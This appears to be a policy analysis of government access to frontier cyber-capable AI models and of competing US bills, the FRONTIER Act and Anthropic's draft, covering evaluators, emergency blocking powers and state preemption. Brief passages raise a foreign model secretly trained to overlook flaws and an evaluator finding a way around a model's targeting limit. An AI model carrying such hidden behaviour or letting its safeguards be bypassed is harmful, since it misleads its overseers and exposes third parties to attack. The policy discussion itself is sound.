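A government that negotiates alone has to accept whatever the developer and Washington offer. The EU's Blueprint is meant to improve on this with common criteria for public bodies, infrastructure operators, security firms and researchers, and with earlier notice of planned access programmes. The Commission will also explore buying access jointly with member states, which should bring better prices and more attention from developers. Joint buying would not have helped on 12 June, however, when Anthropic was under orders to cut off its foreign customers.

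Britain's leverage comes from AISI. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, says it has more overall capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart, and developers get useful findings from it. But in September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI, although comparable American organisations had access. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a major model had been kept from the institute before launch, and British officials feared a wider protectionist shift.

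Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, responded that any British AI strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". He thinks Washington increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset, and might see foreign testing institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. His view is too pessimistic on the evidence so far, since AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September and OpenAI gave the institute GPT-6.2 Astra in November. But the episode shows that a country can spend years building expertise and still lose access to a model without explanation. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wants governments to make independent testing mandatory instead.

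The EU can try something close to that. It has about 450 million consumers, and the Commission can use its August powers to demand access to models on the EU market. ENISA got Mythos 5 five weeks after those powers began, but Anthropic had made the offer before then, and the Commission has not said whether the two were connected. If a smaller country tried this, the developer might stop selling there, which would leave the country's own defenders worse off. Even a large market has limited leverage when the obstacle is an American export order, because a European fine would not persuade a company to break American criminal law.

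Sharing findings is the option that takes the fewest resources. AISI agreed in May to work more closely with Australia's AI Safety Institute, and on 30 June Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on managing the risks of advanced AI (both listed in AISI, 2026). The Commission's AI Office is also joining an evaluation network that AISI coordinates. Every government can learn from a published test result roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. But Germany cannot learn from it which of its own systems are vulnerable, so allies also need a way to pass on specific flaws or run scans for each other. An ally that holds a restricted model would need the developer's permission to do this, and should ask for it in the first contract.

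### Domestic and open models as substitutes

The Commission says in its action plan that without its own models, Europe will keep depending on systems "that others can suddenly switch off". It also admits that public money can cover only part of the cost. So far it has given a group called EUROPA computing time to build an open model in all 24 official EU languages, and is planning a joint research effort with France and Germany. In Britain, companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK are designing what they call the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model", according to RUSI.

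The plan lists €200 million for research on AI and cybersecurity and €100 million for investment in defence start-ups, which are small sums by American standards. The Record compares them with Meta's capital spending, which it expects to reach around $125 billion this year. At that rate, Meta spends about as much in a day as the two European commitments combined. Money is not the only factor, since Chinese developers have come close to the frontier with far less computing power than their American rivals. But a European model that can find flaws as well as Mythos is probably years away, so it would not help with the flaws that attackers can find this winter.

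An open model is a much better substitute. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait, a senior official at AISI, said in June that open models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems. Kimi K3.1 Pro's result in December fits that estimate closely. A government can run an open model on its own computers, so the developer doesn't see its prompts, and no foreign minister or company can switch off a copy the government already has.

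The drawback is that attackers can download the model on the same day, so defenders get no head start. A government can still use it to find roughly what attackers can find now, which would be a large improvement for any agency that has never searched its own systems this way. The leading American models have meanwhile improved, as AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra showed.

Some governments will also distrust a Chinese model. They can limit the risk by using it only to search for bugs, on a machine with no outside connection. The model might have been trained to overlook certain flaws, but running a second model on the same code would make missing them less likely. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and RUSI expects American restrictions to push more countries towards open models. American officials should count that as a drawback of denying allies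 access.

A government that has access to Mythos should still keep an open model installed and tested as a backup. The EU's planned testing platform could help by letting agencies and infrastructure operators try different models on simulated networks before using them on real ones. Participants will have to arrange their own access to each model and pay their own costs, so the platform will most help organisations that already have money and skilled staff.

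### Preparing without any model

The Five Eyes statement recommends five measures, none of which requires a frontier model: disconnecting systems that don't need to be online, installing patches faster, replacing unsupported software, restricting who can log in to important systems, and rehearsing the response to a breach. The statement acknowledges that none of this is new. Restricting logins may take days and cost little, but replacing the old computers in a hospital or a waterworks takes years, so a government that waits for access to Mythos before starting will lose time needlessly.

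Foreign governments can also help repair the software they share with Americans. The Commission's plan includes a trial, due to begin by the end of 2026, in which public bodies and companies sponsor open-source projects that critical infrastructure depends on by giving the maintainers skilled people or AI tools. Maintainers of these projects already have thousands of unrepaired flaws found with American models, so a European engineer could start repairing them without access to any restricted model.

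## Writing a permanent law

A permanent law could settle in advance who can stop a model, on what evidence and for how long, so officials would not have to rely on voluntary agreements or on statutes written for other purposes.

The main bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with two more members from each party. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, presents the bill as part of a wider plan, the Great American AI Act, which he and Trahan had released as a draft in June.

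Anthropic has drafted a rival bill. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks and for automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The company later turned its proposals into the bill and showed it to a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on 16 October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms.

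### Which models and developers to cover

A law triggered by computing power is easy to check because developers know how much they used, but computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Measured hacking ability, the trigger in Executive Order 14409, is a better guide, but someone has to run the tests. Supply to third parties is easy to observe, but a law triggered by it would miss models used only internally.

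The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Every developer of such a model must report serious incidents, and must publish a report on the model when first supplying it to an outside customer. Only "very large" developers must have continuing outside evaluation. These are companies that over the previous three years had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

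A developer must exceed both financial thresholds to face outside evaluation, so a company that spent $20 billion but sold almost nothing would be exempt. This gap is serious because outsiders know least about companies that keep their best models to themselves. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if developers learn to train a model like Mythos with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

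One provision suits programmes like Glasswing. If a developer supplies a model under confidentiality terms for security reasons, it can send its report to the Commerce Department and delay publishing the report until it supplies the model without those terms.

Both proposals use California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act improves on California's law by including a model that helps someone develop a "cyber weapon", so an attack could count even if a criminal directed every step. But the help must be of a kind that "is not publicly available". Now that anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a developer could argue that most of what Mythos 5 offers is publicly available. The drafters should close this gap. They probably did not intend it, since a separate exclusion for public information does not count what other AI models provide.

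The bill also requires developers to report losing control of a model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. The summer's break-ins would probably have had to be reported. The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April probably would not have, because the bill covers access to a model's weights and the chat group could apparently only use the model.

### Who tests the models

Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would hire an evaluator licensed by a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. Applicants for a licence would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and submit their testing methods for approval. Evaluators could lose their licence if models they had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless they had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored them. They would report at least every six months on models in internal use as well as those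 on sale.

Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. He quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

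Bullock is probably right, because a developer that disliked a strict evaluator could hire another one. Under the FRONTIER Act the developer still chooses its evaluator, so licensing does not remove the problem, but an evaluator could at least lose its licence.

The drawback of licensing is delay. Officials would have 180 days to write the rules. Once the first suitable tester had a licence, developers would have up to a year to hire one. If everyone used the full time, compulsory evaluation would start at least 18 months after the law passed. At the pace AISI estimated in February, AI models' time horizons for cyber tasks would double almost four times in that period. Congress could shorten the wait by giving temporary licences to testers who already work with CAISI or AISI.

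### Who can block a model, and on what proof

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who blocks a model | The commerce secretary | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Proof | A "preliminary determination" at first, then a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | A detailed case that the risk is foreseeable and imminent |
| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | For the court to decide |
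| Challenge | A hearing at the department within 30 days of a request; ordinary court review only after a final order | The court hears the case before it blocks the model |
| Other federal powers | Officials may not use them to restrict a model on this ground | Export controls and other national security powers remain, according to Anthropic |

A first order under the FRONTIER Act would take effect as soon as the developer receives it. The secretary would normally have to give the developer a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but could skip this step by explaining in writing why there was no time. The order could apply to particular people, uses or means of access, so officials could cut off one careless customer without affecting others. It would have to state the conditions for lifting it. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to up to ten years in prison.

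The bill sets a lower standard of proof than the term "imminent catastrophic risk" suggests. It defines "imminent" as "present or impending" and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of great harm. On a literal reading, the risk has to be present or impending, but the harm can be remote. A secretary could claim that almost any strong cyber model meets this standard.

Anthropic's draft has the opposite fault. Hashim reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", objects that the judge would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

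Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the power to halt a model "should be guarded against abuse" but that the bar should not be so high that nobody ever uses it. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and argues that officials must be able to take a model down before debating the decision, because some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone.

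Mowshowitz is right about the order of events, but Anthropic's fear of abuse is reasonable. Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick could have imposed the whole 18-day June shutdown without ordinary court review. Anthropic would have received his reasons and could have seen the information behind them. That would have been a real improvement, but his own department would still have held the hearing. Forty-five days would also have used up about a quarter of the head start that Mythos 5 gave defenders.

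American safety law already uses both approaches. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order the miners out immediately, and the operator can contest the order afterward. In most other workplaces, the Labor Department has to ask a court for an order, although a judge can issue one lasting up to five days without first hearing from the employer. Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the secretary's order take effect at once and expire after a week unless a judge extended it. Officials could then act within hours, but could not keep a model offline for long based on one company's private report.

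Cimino also said that Anthropic's draft would leave export controls in place. If so, its strict court test would protect developers much less than it appears to, because a secretary who expected to lose in court could send another export letter instead. The FRONTIER Act would make such a letter unenforceable if it was based substantially on imminent catastrophic risk. But officials could give another reason, such as foreign espionage, and Lutnick's June letter cited a military-intelligence rule.

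### Lessons from nuclear, chemical and health regulation

American nuclear regulators review each power plant's paperwork and, at least once every three years, test its defences with a mock attack. A similar exercise against a frontier developer would show whether an intruder could steal the weights of an unreleased model. Nuclear licensing is a worse guide for an AI law, because a reactor stays much the same for decades and its review can take years, whereas Mythos Preview changed significantly within weeks.

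Chemical security rules show the risk of putting an expiry date in a law. From 2007, the Department of Homeland Security required sites that held dangerous amounts of certain chemicals to assess their risks and follow an approved security plan. When Congress let the programme lapse in July 2023, the department lost the power to enforce the rules at about 3,200 high-risk sites. The quantity of a chemical triggered the rules, much as computing power does in the AI bills. Unlike a tonne of chlorine, though, a trained model can become more dangerous when someone finds a better way to use it.

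American health privacy law lets hospitals choose many of their own security measures, which helps one rule cover both a village clinic and a large insurer. It also requires them to notify patients of a data breach within 60 days. That deadline would be far too long for a flaw in a cyber model, but the duty to tell the people affected is worth copying.

### Whether state law survives

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Hashim expects both the Act and Anthropic's draft to override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois but leave child-safety laws alone. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

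The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have limited its override of state laws to three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected, saying in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) that it would turn a floor into "a federal ceiling". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought the override made it harmful on balance. The FRONTIER Act's override covers a narrower subject but has no end date.

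Developers reasonably argue for a single set of rules, since three states could easily set three different deadlines for reporting one incident. Cimino pointed out that federal law also overrides state law on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. But federal officials license reactors and approve those devices before anyone uses them, while neither AI proposal requires approval before release. The chemical programme and the health privacy law, which are closer to these bills, generally let states set stricter rules.

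The override would also take effect too early. It has no delayed start, but large developers would have a year to publish the safety plans the bill requires. A state could therefore lose its power to enforce similar rules months before the federal ones applied. The override would protect every AI developer, including those too small for the main federal duties. Congress could fix both problems by overriding a state duty only for developers that already have to meet an equivalent federal one.

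### Anthropic's revision, and the case for a pause

Cimino said the draft's language on state law was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). He wanted to make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the harm thresholds. On 7 December Amodei said he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

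On 30 November, Amodei (2026) had already proposed a considerably stronger law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It had five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in each company, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and a slower pace at the frontier. Embedded evaluators would be especially useful for models that have no outside customers. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, noted that Amodei's proposals had met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic.

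In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. He argues that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. For cyber defence, a deal would give maintainers time to work through their backlog. If the United States paused without one, Chinese developers would catch up sooner, shortening defenders' head start.

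### A serious weakness in a model that 50 firms use

Suppose a very large developer gives 50 firms a model that should attack only the systems each firm names. An evaluator finds a reliable way around that limit, so a dishonest employee at any of the firms could use the model against anyone, though nobody has yet. The table assumes the evaluators are already in place. Its last column shows what would happen if Congress passed nothing and kept relying on voluntary standards.

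| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Voluntary standards only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of it | The developer, the Commerce Department and state attorneys general who have signed up for reports | The developer, and the department if the risk is imminent | The developer, and officials if it has promised to tell them |
| Who decides | The commerce secretary | A federal judge, if the department asks | The developer, unless officials use another law |
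| How soon | Referral within 72 hours if the risk is imminent, then an order as soon as the same day; up to 28 days for the developer's formal response to a lesser weakness | Referral within 72 hours of the end of the assessment, then as long as the court takes | Whenever the developer chooses |
| Defenders' access meanwhile | Continues until the secretary acts, who can then stop all or part of it | Continues until the judge acts, unless the developer suspends it | Continues unless the developer or an export order stops it |

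The two 72-hour deadlines start at different points. Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator's time starts when it concludes that the risk is imminent. Under Anthropic's draft, it starts when the assessment ends, so an evaluator that found the weakness in the first week of a two-month assessment could apparently wait until the end.

The department would also struggle to persuade a judge under Anthropic's draft, because it would have to show an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage when nobody had exploited the flaw and the developer had vetted the firms. The judge might be right to refuse to block the model if the developer could watch every account closely until it fixed the flaw. A secretary using the FRONTIER Act could order that monitoring and let the firms keep searching their own code.

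Neither proposal appears to require anyone to tell the 50 firms. The FRONTIER Act would make developers publish edited versions of the evaluators' regular reports, but not of urgent ones, and the secretary would publish only final orders. Some secrecy is sensible, because a public description would teach attackers the trick. But the firms are best placed to notice an employee misusing the model, so the law should require the developer to warn them confidentially within a day or two.

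### Prospects after the midterms

The FRONTIER Act was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If both chambers don't pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Republican Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing their own bill on advanced AI, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk (2026).

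Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. Their majorities should help a safety bill but make a broad override of state law harder to pass. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported that industry, civil society and labour groups had all opposed the June draft. Cimino said some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any bill that did not constrain regulation, so removing the override could lose Republican votes.

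President Trump would still have to sign the bill, or two-thirds of each chamber would have to override his veto. His June order ruled out mandatory licensing under its own terms, and the FRONTIER Act would limit his ability to restrict models under other laws. But the act would also give Commerce Secretary Lutnick clear authority for something he did in June on doubtful grounds. If the argument over state law blocks the whole bill, Congress could pass the emergency powers separately, because they need neither licensed evaluators nor an override of state law.
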